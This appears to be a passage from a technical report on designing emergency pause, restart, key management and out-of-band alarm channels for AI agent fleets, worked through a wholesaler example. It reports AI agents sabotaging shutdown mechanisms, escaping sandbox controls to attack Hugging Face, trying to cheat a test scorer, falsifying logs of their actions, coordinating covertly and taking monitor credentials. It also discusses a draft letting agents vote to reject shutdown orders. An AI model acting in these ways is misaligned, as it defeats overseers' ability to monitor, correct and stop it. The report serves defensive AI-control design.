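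A pause order is easier to check than a blockchain transaction because it can be a short sentence, such as "Pause all 300 purchasing agents until a restart vote". The keyholder's device should build that sentence from the exact data it signs and refuse to sign anything it cannot display in full. Rivas and colleagues also suggest a separate service that checks each order against a fixed policy. At the wholesaler, the service could reject any order except one to pause or restart a listed group of agents.

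Keyholders should also compare the requests they receive. Schrock warns that whoever collects the approvals can show each person a different version. Keyholders can read the scope and order number to one another before signing a restart, but they may not have time to do so before a pause.

Signers can also approve exactly what they see and be wrong about the facts behind it. In September 2026, about 4,000 bitcoin, worth some $320 million, left Liquid, a network that issues tokens backed by bitcoin. Protos' *How 4,000 BTC walked out of Blockstream’s Liquid Network* reports that the withdrawal had valid signatures from 11 of the network's 15 keys, although the tokens exchanged for the bitcoin should never have existed. Liquid denied that anyone had compromised a key, and Protos could not establish which software fault was responsible. If the wholesaler's keyholders all rely on one report that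 the price data are correct, four signatures on a restart provide little assurance beyond that report.

### Separate keys for pausing and restarting

Each keyholder should have one key for pausing and another for restarting. The holder may need the pause key at any hour, so they carry it on a small device, which could be lost or stolen. The restart key can stay in an office safe, since a restart takes at least 24 hours.

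If the same key authorized both pauses and restarts, someone who stole four of the carried devices could restart a dangerous system. An attacker could also turn a pause order into a restart order with only a small change, much like the single value changed in the Bybit case. With separate keys, a verifier rejects any restart order signed with pause keys, even if the attacker has deceived every holder.

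Radiant Capital's *Post-mortem* describes two safeguards in place after the theft: changes to the system have to wait 72 hours, and a separate group of signers can pause the markets. The separation is only partial because that group can also lift a pause, so an attacker who took control of it could restart the markets.

### Replacing lost, stolen and outdated keys

When a keyholder leaves, the firm should cancel both of that person's keys at every enforcement point on the same day. It should then query each service for the keys and permissions it still accepts. A check like this could have found the permission that Axie DAO left open for more than three months.

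Removing a key should be faster than adding one. A new key gives someone power, so the wholesaler could require four approvals and the timelock to add one. Using the same procedure to remove a stolen key would leave it valid for at least another day, so any two keyholders should be able to suspend it immediately.

The power to suspend keys needs a limit, because an attacker with two captured keys could suspend the three honest holders' keys and prevent any pause. The wholesaler could allow only one pause key to be suspended at a time. The attacker could then suspend one honest holder's key, but the other two honest holders could still order a pause. Restart keys need no such limit, since suspending them can only delay a restart.

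Suspending one of the five pause keys lowers the chance that a quorum of two can act in an emergency from 99.3% to 97.3%, assuming an 80% chance of reaching each holder. The firm can accept the lower chance for a few days, but not for months.

The new list has to reach every service. Schrock requires that an approval signed under one version of the policy never count under another, which cancels any approvals a departed holder signed in advance. But if the bank still has last week's list, it would also reject a genuine pause order signed under the new one. For a day or two after a change, services should accept pause orders signed under either list, except those from suspended keys, but should accept restart orders only under the new list.

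An attacker who deceived key holders once can deceive them again after the keys are replaced. Drift replaced its group of signers on March 27, 2026, five days before the theft, and Four Pillars reports that the attacker regained access to signers in the new group. A firm that replaces keys after an attack also has to find out how the attacker reached the people who held them.

If two of the five restart keys are lost, the wholesaler can never collect the four approvals it needs, even to register new keys. Liquid has three backup keys for this situation, any two of which can release its bitcoin after about 56 days. At $50,000 an hour, a wait that long would cost the wholesaler about $67 million. A one-week wait would cost $8.4 million and still give the remaining keyholders time to object. The wholesaler could use Shamir's scheme to split a backup key among its bank, its lawyer and its board,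 rebuild the key on a clean, offline computer, and replace it after one use.

### No agent may hold or handle a key

An agent with a restart key could help end its own pause, and one with a pause key could halt other agents that were working properly. An agent's approval adds no independent judgement if the agent shares a model, data or instructions with the agents under suspicion. Since some agents have sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in experiments, the wholesaler should not assume an agent will leave its key unused.

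Keeping agents away from the secret keys is not enough. The Bybit attackers didn't need to steal the signers' keys, because they controlled the page where the signers read the order. An agent that writes the summary on a keyholder's screen, or manages the list of public keys or the firm's password store, would be in a similar position. So would a coding agent on the laptop of a developer who maintains the signing software. The firm should ban agents from all of these machines and accounts, and have people review every change to the signing software.

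Keyholders may have AI assistants that can read messages and press buttons on their phones or computers. Keyholders should therefore sign orders on a separate device that requires a physical touch and a PIN for each order. An assistant could still send a false request, but it couldn't sign the order.

The automatic monitors need an exception, because any two of the three can pause all the agents for an hour. Each can have a key that works only for these short pauses and never counts towards the keyholders' quorum or a restart. If a monitor uses a language model to judge the agents' behaviour, the model should only produce a score. A simple program on another machine would sign the pause order if the score crossed a fixed limit, so the model would never have access to the key.

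## Carry the alarm and the order outside the agents' reach

A signature proves who approved an order but doesn't ensure that the order arrives. In the running example, the monitor's call reached the keyholders at 02:10 and their order took effect at 02:23. If the purchasing agents had controlled the firm's phones and network, they might have blocked both messages. The designer has to find routes that the agents can't interfere with and decide what happens if every route fails.

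### The alarm, the discussion and the order

A pause involves three messages. A monitor sends the alarm to the keyholders, the keyholders discuss it, and they send an order to the services that enforce the pause. The damage depends on which message the agents can reach and what they can do to it.

| Message | If agents can read it | If agents can forge it | If agents can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
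| Alarm | They know that someone has noticed them and can hide what they did | False alarms cause needless pauses, and a false all-clear prevents a necessary one | Nobody acts, because silence looks like a quiet night |
| Discussion | They learn what the pause will cover and when it will start | A message in a colleague's name can convince the others that the problem is solved | Each keyholder has to decide alone |
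| Order | They get a short warning | They can pause or restart systems themselves, unless the services check signatures | They keep running after a quorum has approved the pause |

A blocked alarm is the hardest failure to notice. The wholesaler can detect it by having the monitor send a short signal to the keyholders' phones every minute and setting each phone to sound an alarm after three missed signals. Agents that cut the connection would then set off the phone alarms three or four minutes later.

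The alarm also depends on the records the monitor reads. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the attack on Hugging Face, found that agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained false entries, all small in scale. METR relied heavily on AI tools to search the transcripts, so the percentage is approximate. The wholesaler's spending monitor avoids this problem because it reads the payment service's figures, which the agents can't edit.

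Agents eavesdropping on the discussion are a greater danger than agents blocking it. Under a two-of-five rule, two keyholders can each approve a pause without speaking to one another, provided the alarm gives them enough information. If the agents can read the discussion, they learn which accounts the firm will close first. ArmorText's *Out-of-Band or Out of Luck*, a podcast from a secure-communications vendor, warns that intruders search a victim's email and chat and even join its incident calls. During the July attack, agents obtained working credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, according to OpenAI's technical report. Staff could not have safely planned a response there, whether or not the agents ever read their messages.

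Signatures and order numbers already protect the order against forgery and replay. To protect it against blocking, the wholesaler can send it by two routes and have each service return a signed receipt. If a keyholder sees no receipt within 30 seconds, they phone the service's duty desk.

### The attack on Hugging Face

After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the company and OpenAI took a week to establish that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

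OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, found login details left exposed online, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which dates the campaign from July 9 to 13 because it includes earlier steps through other companies' systems.

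OpenAI had received warnings before the attack. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders found that agents were using a shared software store to exchange messages. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On July 4, the agents' activity made the store unavailable. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the store. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but the leaders of the incident response did not realise that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the next day the agents had a new message board. People at OpenAI had received the alarms both times, but those who needed the June findings in July had not been given them.

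Hugging Face detected the intrusion, removed the attacker and announced the attack on July 16. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents but could not identify the model behind them. It had also informed law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data.

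At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the company's own systems. Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents obtained credentials belonging to the monitoring tool. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and had found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its responsibility only because it made the routine request to cancel the credentials. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

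Better contact between OpenAI and Hugging Face after July 16 might have limited the damage at OpenAI, though the break-in at Hugging Face was already over. The tests were still running on July 19, when agents broke further into OpenAI's systems, in one case with keys left over from the earlier activity. If the two companies had compared server addresses and account names on July 17, OpenAI might have stopped the tests two days sooner, but Hugging Face would have needed to notice the OpenAI address by then.

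OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR did not examine that claim because its investigation excluded OpenAI's planned improvements.

The wholesaler should exchange duty phone numbers with its bank, its model provider and its main suppliers. When one of them reports strange activity, the wholesaler should ask whether its own agents could be the cause, as well as whether the activity has affected it. The partners also need to agree on what is serious enough to report. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) set thresholds for US federal civilian agencies to coordinate with CISA, the national cybersecurity agency. Private firms can write similar thresholds into their contracts.

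### Official guidance on backup channels

Governments already advise organisations to prepare backup ways to communicate during a cyber incident. CISA's *Communicating Under Pressure*, issued with the FBI and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, is for service providers that suffer an outage. According to TechInformed, it recommends naming the people in charge beforehand and testing backup channels such as radios, phone trees, conference lines and a second messaging system. A practitioner writing in Security Magazine adds that the guidance tells organisations to assume their own telecommunications may fail. He begins his exercises by taking away a client's email and chat, and finds that most organisations cannot cope.

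That guidance is mainly about keeping customers informed when systems break, so it deals more with blocked messages than with eavesdropping. Attackers can target the backup too. In IT Brew's *An action plan when a cyberattack takes down comms* (2023), Bryan Vorndran of the FBI's cyber division describes chief executives who could not use their personal phones because attackers had compromised the phones and flooded them with automated calls and texts. An attacker could do the same to the wholesaler's keyholders, so their alarm phones should have unlisted numbers and accept calls only from the monitor and from each other.

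Tyler Hudak of the security consultancy TrustedSec gives the strictest rule in *To OOB, or Not to OOB?* (2022). The backup should use none of the organisation's normal infrastructure, and staff should set it up and test it before an incident.

All this advice assumes a human attacker who has to break into the victim's email or chat. But a firm may already have given its agents access to both, for example to summarise meetings or answer messages. The wholesaler should therefore list every communication tool its agents can use and use none of them in the pause procedure, even if nobody has attacked those tools.

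### Comparing the channels

The table compares four kinds of channel. A dedicated management network is a separate set of connections and accounts that engineers use to control servers when the main network fails.

| Channel | Speed | How the receiver checks the sender | What it may share with the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone on a second mobile network | Under a minute, if the keyholder wakes up | Call-back and code word, or a signed message | Masts, cables or power that both networks use; the firm's online contact list |
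| Satellite phone or two-way radio | Minutes; a satellite phone usually needs open sky and a radio has limited range | Code word; outsiders can hear an unencrypted radio | Very little, if staff keep it charged and store the numbers on paper |
| Dedicated management network | Seconds | Signed orders and separate accounts | Administrators, power and sometimes the same internet line |
| Physical switch | Immediate, once someone reaches it | A lock, or a guard who knows the keyholder | The building; it cuts only what engineers have wired to it |

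A second channel adds less protection if the same fault can disable both. Suppose each channel has a 5% chance of failing in an emergency. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.25% of emergencies. But if both rely on one telephone exchange that fails in 2% of emergencies, both fail at least eight times as often. A phone contract with a second company may not solve this, because many phone companies rent another company's network.

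Other dependencies show up only during an incident. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because the evidence contained real attack commands. It switched to a model it ran on its own machines, and now advises others to have one ready. The wholesaler could face a similar problem if its keyholders needed the paused provider's model to read the evidence.

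The wholesaler can raise the alarm using phones on two networks that share no equipment. The keyholders can talk on a conference line that the firm's IT department does not run. They can send the signed order over mobile data and use the management network as a second route to the firm's own machines. This firm probably doesn't need satellite phones, but a power grid operator might, since its own failure could take down the local phone network.

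If the outgoing queue runs on a machine in the wholesaler's building, a physical switch there would be useful. Unplugging the machine stops new orders without any software, but it also lets one person stop all purchasing, so it should follow the rule for a pause by a single keyholder. A timer could reconnect the machine after an hour unless a second keyholder has confirmed the pause.

### Checks against faked voices

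Software can imitate a person's voice, so a call that sounds like the head of finance may come from an attacker or an agent. Faking a voice doesn't let the caller produce a valid signature, but the caller can still mislead the other keyholders during their discussion. The caller can also deceive a supplier's duty desk that takes orders by phone because it cannot check signatures.

One defence against impostors is a call-back, in which the person who receives the call hangs up and dials the caller's number from a printed list. An impostor would then also have to control the real keyholder's phone. A code word protects against some attacks on the phone itself. The keyholders agree on a list of words in person, keep it on paper and use each word once. The wholesaler should use both defences, because the call-back fails if an attacker has diverted the number, and the code word fails if somebody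 saves the list in a file that the agents can read.

Suppose these checks take two minutes. If the bank checked before acting during the runaway ordering, the wholesaler would lose another $67,000. If the bank froze payments and orders first and the call turned out to be fake, the wholesaler would lose about $1,700 in idle time. Freezing first is cheaper on average if more than about 2.4% of such calls are genuine. For a restart, the bank should complete both checks before it acts, because two more idle minutes cost very little.

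### Leases

Even several independent routes may all fail. A lease covers that case by making a pause the default. It permits the agents to run for a fixed period, after which the enforcement point starts to refuse their requests unless someone has renewed the lease. Agents that block every message also block the renewal, so they still end up paused.

A bank or model provider has to check the lease against its own clock. If the harness checked it, an agent that controlled its machine could turn the clock back or remove the check. The program that renews the lease also has to stop renewing as soon as the keyholders order a pause. Otherwise it would keep a runaway agent going indefinitely.

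OpenAI is developing a control on a similar principle. It would terminate the test if an alert was severe enough to page staff and nobody responded within a short period. The agents would then gain nothing by keeping staff from seeing the page, provided the alert reached the program that stops the test.

With a lease, an ordinary network fault can stop healthy agents. Suppose the connection between the wholesaler's renewal server and the payment service fails 12 times a year. The lengths of the outages follow an exponential distribution with a mean of five minutes, so the chance that one lasts longer than t minutes is e^(−t/5). The server renews the lease every two minutes and, if a renewal fails, keeps retrying until one succeeds.

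Under a 10-minute lease, the agents have between 8 and 10 minutes left when an outage begins, depending on when the last renewal took place. The expected number of needless stops a year is therefore between

12 × e^(−10/5) ≈ 1.6 and 12 × e^(−8/5) ≈ 2.4.

The same calculation gives the figures for longer leases. The last column shows the most the agents could lose if they went wrong just after a renewal and no order reached the payment service.

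| Length of lease | Needless stops a year | Greatest loss before the lease lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.6 to 2.4 | $333,000 |
| 20 minutes | 0.2 to 0.3 | $667,000 |
| 30 minutes | 0.03 to 0.04 | $1 million |

A 30-minute lease would cause a needless stop about once in 27 years, but agents cut off from the keyholders could run for up to half an hour.

The better choice depends on how the agents restart after a lapse. If every lapse required a 24-hour timelock, each would cost the wholesaler $1.2 million, and needless stops under a 10-minute lease would cost about $2.4 million a year. If the agents could resume as soon as the connection returned, each stop would last another five minutes on average and cost about $4,200, for a total of about $8,000 a year.

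A lapse alone should therefore not count as a pause. When the connection returns, the renewal server should let the agents resume if no keyholder has ordered a pause and no monitor signals danger. Otherwise, the restart rules should apply. Still assuming one emergency every ten years, the 10-minute lease under this rule has a smaller expected loss than the 30-minute one if the pause order fails to get through in more than about one in eight emergencies.

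The exponential distribution probably understates how often long outages occur. If a digger cuts a cable and the repair takes four hours, the agents will stop under any of these leases. An agent that controls drug pumps would have to hand them over to its simpler controller when the lease lapses.

### Who renews the lease

Several parties can share the power to renew. If k of n parties must renew, any n − k + 1 of them can stop the agents by not renewing, just as n − k + 1 can block a pause that requires k parties. If four of the wholesaler's five keyholders had to renew, any two could stop the agents, the same number that can order a pause.

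But people cannot renew a lease every two minutes, and even a daily renewal would be unreliable. If each keyholder were available 80% of the time, a renewal that needed four of the five would fail on about 96 days a year. The real number should be lower, since people can plan for a daily appointment better than for an emergency, but missed renewals would still stop the firm's agents far too often.

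The wholesaler could instead use three renewal servers, one run by the firm itself, one by its auditor and one by a hosting company, and require two of them to renew the lease. If each server were down 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two would be down at once for about 2.6 hours a year, compared with 88 hours for a single server. The keyholders would send a pause order to all three servers as well as to the payment service. An attacker would have to control two servers to keep renewing the lease after a pause order, or disable two to make it lapse.

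### Check-ins in the AIGA draft

*AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026) proposes leases for all kinds of AI agents. Like EP-QUORUM, it is an individual Internet-Draft; it is dated January 2026 and expires on July 30. Each agent would run on top of a kernel, a protected program that the agent could not change. The kernel would regularly send a regional authority evidence that the agent was in its approved state. In return, the authority would issue a "liveness token", a signed permission that soon expires.

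The riskier the agent, the more often it has to check in:

| Tier | Examples | Check-in | Time it may run offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Chatbots, filters | Every 24 hours | No limit |
| T1 | Coding assistants | Every hour | No limit |
| T2 | Trading bots, vehicles | Every 5 minutes | 1 hour |
| T3 | Critical infrastructure | Continuous | 5 minutes |
| T4 | Weapons | Real time | None |

The check-in does not work as an emergency stop for the two lowest tiers, because their agents can carry on indefinitely after losing contact. The wholesaler's agents would probably belong to T2, where an hour offline could cost $2 million. Under the T3 limit of five minutes, the outages in the lease example would interrupt them about 4.4 times a year. When a T3 agent reaches its offline limit, it enters a restricted mode in which it can only contact the authority and carry out actions approved in advance.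 For a grid or a hospital, this is safer than switching the agent off.

The draft also includes a human board that votes by quorum, for example three of five. A panel of five AI models first approves the routine changes an agent wants to make to itself, and the board then decides on the risky ones. The board does not vote on pauses. Authorities in several regions have to sign an order to shut down a whole fleet, such as every T2 agent in North America. A restart needs a token from the authority, and possibly the consent of a second region if it counts as a high-risk approval. Stopping a whole fleet may therefore require wider agreement than restarting it, the reverse of the wholesaler's rule. Aylward requires several signatures to prevent misuse, which is understandable when one order could halt thousands of firms' agents, but gathering them could take a long time.

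A more troubling feature lets T3 and T4 agents vote on whether to obey. If an order, such as one to shut down a hospital, seems abnormal under the agents' own policy and more than 75% of them vote to reject it, the fleet ignores it, enters restricted mode and alerts the human board. This defends against a hacked or malicious authority. But agents that share a model may also share a fault, and about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents coordinated without permission. The restricted mode limits the harm only if the kernel still works. An order that seems abnormal should go to people on a separate channel, and the agents should have no vote.

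### Coordinated halts and chips that need a licence

A danger that involves many companies may require a halt across all of them. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis argue in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that governments may want to prepare the technical means for a coordinated halt to dangerous AI development and use.

Such a halt also needs communication channels set up before a crisis. Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, recommends emergency lines between AI companies and governments, and private channels between states like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. It also wants companies and governments to agree in advance on "red lines" that would trigger a shutdown of models, so that they don't have to negotiate from scratch during an emergency. Because it expects binding global agreements on autonomous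 systems to take decades, it urges developers to build kill switches now.

An order over a hotline works only if the company obeys it, but a lease built into the chips that run AI models would not depend on the company's cooperation. Chatham House mentions chips with a "call-home" function, which would track where and how people use them, but says the technology does not yet exist at scale. A stricter chip could enforce a lease by running only while it held a current licence signed by an outside body. If that body stopped issuing licences, the chip would stop when its last one expired.

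This would be a poor emergency stop for a firm like the wholesaler. Under a 30-day licence, a dangerous system could run for up to 30 days after the decision to halt it. A licence of a few minutes would make every data centre depend on a constant connection to the licensing body. Stopping a chip would also stop everything else running on it, which could include a hospital's software. Chips already in use would keep running without a licence until their owners replaced them. The method is better suited to the slow problem of an operator who refuses to obey a lawful halt.

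The main objection to licensing is the power it would give to whoever issues the licences. A single government or manufacturer could shut down a rival's data centres by not renewing their licences. Barnett and colleagues list concentration of power among the risks of advanced AI, and such a licensing body could increase that risk.

Sharing the power among several governments reduces this danger, but again raises the problem of how many must agree. If four of five governments had to approve each renewal, any two could stop every licensed chip in the world. If only two had to approve, it would take four to stop the chips, but any two could keep a dangerous system running against the wishes of the other three. A long licence would give a data centre's owner time to contest a refusal in court, but a dangerous system could keep running during that time.

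## Delay and stage the restart

Four of the wholesaler's five keyholders had approved the restart by 16:00, but the agents stayed idle for another 24 hours. All four may have relied on the same mistaken report. The delay gives engineers time to find a fault that the report missed and gives everyone else time to object. It also costs $50,000 an hour, so the designer has to justify its length and plan what staff will do during it.

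### The steps of a timelocked restart

Before a restart, the engineer who corrected the price data writes a proposal that describes the fault, the repair and the tests, and records which versions of the software, instructions and data the agents used in the tests. If any of these change later, the approval should lapse because the tests no longer cover what will run. Someone who did not make the repair should also confirm the repair using a separate source, such as a second price feed.

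The keyholders then sign the restart order with their restart keys. Given the reply times assumed earlier, the fourth of five approvals arrives after about 26 minutes on average, which is short compared with the delay that follows.

When the fourth approval arrives, the verifier starts the delay and tells all the keyholders, the bank and the model provider when it will end. This notice matters most if the approvals are false. A thief who had copied four restart keys could otherwise wait out the delay unnoticed, but a keyholder who sees their name on an order they never signed can raise the alarm.

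During the veto window, any two keyholders can cancel the restart. This gives them no new power, because any two could order another pause as soon as the agents resumed. The window should stay open for the whole delay, since a fault found in the last hour is as dangerous as one found in the first. After a veto, the engineer has to submit a new proposal, and the delay starts again.

Lifting the pause and starting the agents should be separate actions. When the delay ends, the verifiers stop refusing the agents' requests, but no agent should start until an operator starts it. Otherwise the harness could immediately send every order it had queued or retried since 02:23, including those based on the faulty prices. The operator should first empty those queues, then start the agents when enough staff are at work to watch them. During a watch period after the restart, the monitors use stricter limits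 and staff compare the agents' orders with normal buying.

### Who keeps the clock

An attacker who controls the clock can skip the delay. The payment service, the outgoing queue and the model provider should each measure the delay on its own clock, as with a lease, starting when it receives the fourth valid approval. Each should count elapsed minutes with a counter that only goes up, so nobody can end the delay by setting the machine's date forward.

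Three separate clocks reduce the harm from a single failure. If the bank's clock ran fast and ended the delay ten hours early, the outgoing queue would still hold the agents' orders.

The length of the delay is a setting, so the rule for changes to the verifier's software should cover it too. Any change to the length should take effect only after the delay currently in force has passed. Keyholders who wanted to avoid a 24-hour delay would then have to wait 24 hours before they could shorten it.

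### Axient's pause rule

*Axient* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes a blockchain service that lends money to people who bet on the outcome of events. An emergency account called the guardian can pause every operation that increases risk in all of the service's modules with one transaction. To lift the pause, someone has to queue the change in a governance timelock and then execute it. The guardian can impose the pause quickly but cannot lift it, which is the same asymmetry as in the wholesaler's rule.

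The design sorts every operation that changes the service's records into four classes: those that increase risk, those that reduce it, those for recovery only and those for administrators. A pause blocks operations that increase risk but allows those that reduce it, so a borrower can still close a dangerous position. An order already in the market may stay there only if it clearly reduces risk. The wholesaler could sort its agents' open orders in the same way and keep those that clearly reduce risk, such as a request to return surplus goods.

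Permissions granted before a pause may also be out of date after it. If the market has begun a new order book while a borrower still owes money, the service withdraws the authority to take on more risk. The wholesaler's agents could face a similar problem after a day and a half, when suppliers' quotes have expired and staff have already bought some goods by hand. The agents should read current stock and prices before placing an order.

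To stop anyone from changing these rules unnoticed, the service keeps a sealed list of its programs, roles and pause targets, with a code calculated from the list's contents. It does not operate if the running system differs from the list. The wholesaler could give each keyholder a copy of a similar code that covers the length of the delay.

If any module fails to accept the guardian's pause, the whole transaction fails and nothing pauses. On a single blockchain, this avoids a half-paused service, and a failure should be rare. The same rule would be dangerous for AI agents, because the wholesaler's pause order goes to a bank, a model provider and dozens of suppliers, and one of them may well be unreachable. Each should pause as soon as it receives a valid order, whatever the others do.

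Nechepurenko works for the company behind Axient and tested the service only on local machines with test money. The tests show that a programmer can build the rule, but they provide little evidence of how people would use it in an emergency.

### How long to wait

The best delay balances the cost of idle agents against the cost of restarting with a hidden fault. Let c be the cost of an idle hour, q the chance that a fault remains after the repair, M the loss if nobody finds it before the restart, and s the average number of hours that staff need to find it. If the search time follows an exponential distribution, the chance that a remaining fault is still hidden after t hours is e^(−t/s). The expected cost of a delay of t hours is then

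ct + qM e^(−t/s).

The first term grows with every hour of waiting and the second shrinks. Waiting is worthwhile until one more hour costs as much as it saves, which happens at

t = s × ln(qM / (sc)).

If qM is smaller than sc, the formula gives a negative number and the agents should restart at once.

Suppose a fault remains with probability 0.2, staff take 12 hours on average to find it, and missing it costs $10 million. If each idle hour costs $50,000, the best delay is 12 × ln(2,000,000 / 600,000), or about 14 hours. At $5,000 an hour, it is about 42 hours.

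| Delay | Expected cost at $50,000 an idle hour | Expected cost at $5,000 an idle hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.00 million | $2.00 million |
| 14 hours | **$1.32 million** | $0.69 million |
| 24 hours | $1.47 million | $0.39 million |
| 42 hours | $2.16 million | **$0.27 million** |
| 72 hours | $3.60 million | $0.36 million |

The wholesaler's placeholder of 24 hours therefore costs about $150,000 more per restart than 14 hours. Any delay above about 38 hours, such as a three-day wait, costs the firm more than no delay. For a system whose idle time costs more than about $167,000 an hour, the formula gives a delay of zero. An agent that runs a power grid may be such a system, in which case its operator has to rely on something other than waiting.

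The chance of a remaining fault depends on why the keyholders paused. If the alarm was false, there may be no fault to find. When waiting costs $50,000 an hour, it is not worthwhile if the chance of a fault is below 6%. But if the rule skipped the delay after false alarms, an attacker could avoid the delay by claiming that an alarm was false. The wholesaler could require the auditor to sign any such claim in addition to the usual four approvals, and keep a two-hour delay so that honest keyholders still have time to notice a forged order.

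With this shorter route, a false alarm that took one hour to investigate and two hours to lift would cost $150,000. In the earlier calculation, requiring a second approval for a pause became worthwhile only when a wrongful pause cost about $250,000. Shortening the wait after a false alarm therefore strengthens the case for letting one person stop the agents.

When a pause stops only a single task, one person may be enough to approve the restart too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that when a safety monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the company may ask the user to review the action before the task continues. Requiring four people to vote after every such pause would make the tools unusable.

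### Weak points in the formula

The wholesaler has to guess q and M. Doubling either adds about eight hours to the best delay, and halving it removes about eight. The average search time matters less. An average of 6 hours gives a best delay of 11 hours and an average of 24 gives 12, and at $50,000 an hour no average gives more than 15. The best delay stays short because staff who search quickly soon have little left to find, while slow searching achieves too little each hour to justify waiting longer.

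The formula assumes that staff are equally likely to find a remaining fault in any hour. In practice they probably find the easy faults first, so a fault that has survived ten hours may be unusually hard to find. The delay also helps only while staff are searching. A 14-hour delay that begins at 16:00 ends at 06:00, and if the engineers sleep through most of it, the firm waits 14 hours for perhaps five hours of inspection. The wholesaler should pay for a night shift or pass the work to its branch in another time zone.

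Finding a fault also adds idle time, because engineers have to repair it and the delay then starts again. If this added 20 idle hours, at a cost of $1 million, the best delay would fall slightly, to about 13 hours.

A more serious problem is that some faults appear only when the agents are working. If half of the faults are of this kind, waiting cannot reveal them, and the best delay falls to about six hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

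### Restarting in stages

A staged restart lets the agents work again while limiting the harm they can do. The wholesaler could use three stages:

| Stage | What the agents may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only, 6 hours | All 300 agents draft orders, but the outgoing queue holds every one | Quantities are normal, and a sample of prices matches the second feed |
| Small share, 4 hours | 30 agents, spread across different kinds of goods, place real orders | All three monitors show normal spending, prices and stock |
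| Full, with a 24-hour watch period | All 300 agents place orders under a spending limit | Nobody has ordered a new pause |

The read-only stage can run during the timelock because the agents send no orders outside the firm at that stage. Staff then spend the delay watching the repaired agents work, as well as reading code and records.

Suppose that a hidden fault appears after 4 hours on average once the agents are drafting or placing orders, compared with 12 hours when staff can only inspect them. Suppose too that a fault among 30 agents costs $1 million, a tenth of the full loss. The costs are then as follows:

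- Six read-only hours cost $300,000 in idle time and reduce the chance of a hidden fault from 20% to about 4.5%.
- Four hours with 30 agents cost $180,000, because nine-tenths of the agents are still idle. There is a 2.8% chance that a fault appears here, which adds $28,000.
- The remaining 1.6% chance of a $10 million loss at full restart adds about $164,000.

The total is about $670,000, roughly half the cost of the best simple delay. The agents also return to full work four hours sooner.

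This saving comes from finding faults faster, and running a small share of the agents does not by itself speed that up. If staff needed 12 hours on average to find a fault whether or not the 30 agents were running, the best plan that relied only on the 30-agent stage would cost $1.39 million, slightly more than keeping every agent idle for 14 hours. A designer who proposes a staged restart should therefore explain which faults each stage is likely to reveal.

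Some faults will not show up in either early stage. Thirty agents may buy sensibly, but 300 may compete for the same stock and drive up its price. An agent might also behave well during the read-only stage because it can tell that nobody will fulfil its orders. The wholesaler should give the read-only agents saved copies of suppliers' pages, so that they cannot confirm a request by opening a live page. For training, OpenAI has built a similar "offline world" of stored web pages that agents can use instead of live sites, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

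A spending limit during the watch period can save more than either a delay or a small first group. The runaway agents ordered forty times the normal volume and wasted $2 million an hour, so normal orders come to roughly $50,000 an hour. If the payment service refused anything above twice that amount, a renewed failure would waste about $50,000 an hour, or $250,000 over five hours instead of $10 million. At that loss, the formula gives a delay of zero. But the limit catches only faults that raise spending, so it might miss an agent that sends customers' data to the wrong supplier. It could also hold back legitimate orders if the agents have to restock after the pause.

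Closer monitoring also takes more computing power. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the model output it checks. A watch period with a fixed end lets the wholesaler use its strictest checks for a day without running them all year.

The four keyholders should approve the whole plan at the start, including the conditions for each stage. If every stage needed a new vote and another 14-hour delay, a three-stage restart would take 28 hours longer and cost about $1.4 million more. Moving back should be easier than moving forward, so any one keyholder should be able to return the agents to the previous stage.

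### When a delay blocks a repair

A timelock can also prolong the harm it is meant to prevent. *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (Axelsen, Jensen and Ross, 2022) explains that a smart contract carries out its rules unconditionally and irreversibly for as long as its blockchain is active. If a contract overpays customers by mistake and every change to it must wait seven days, it can keep overpaying for a week after its developers have written the correction.

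Engineers can correct the price data used by the wholesaler's agents immediately, because the agents stay blocked until the restart. The problem arises with systems that have to keep working during the pause. Suppose the staff account for cancelling orders fails at 03:00, and suppliers will accept cancellations worth $400,000 until the end of the day. If restoring the account requires four approvals and a 24-hour wait, the goods will ship before staff can cancel the orders.

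The remedy is a fast path for changes that can only reduce risk. Two keyholders could approve such a change, and it would take effect at once. The firm should list these changes in advance:

- lowering a spending limit
- removing a supplier or website from the agents' list of approved destinations
- withdrawing an agent's permission
- cancelling an order that a supplier has not yet sent
- restoring an earlier, tested version of the cancellation account.

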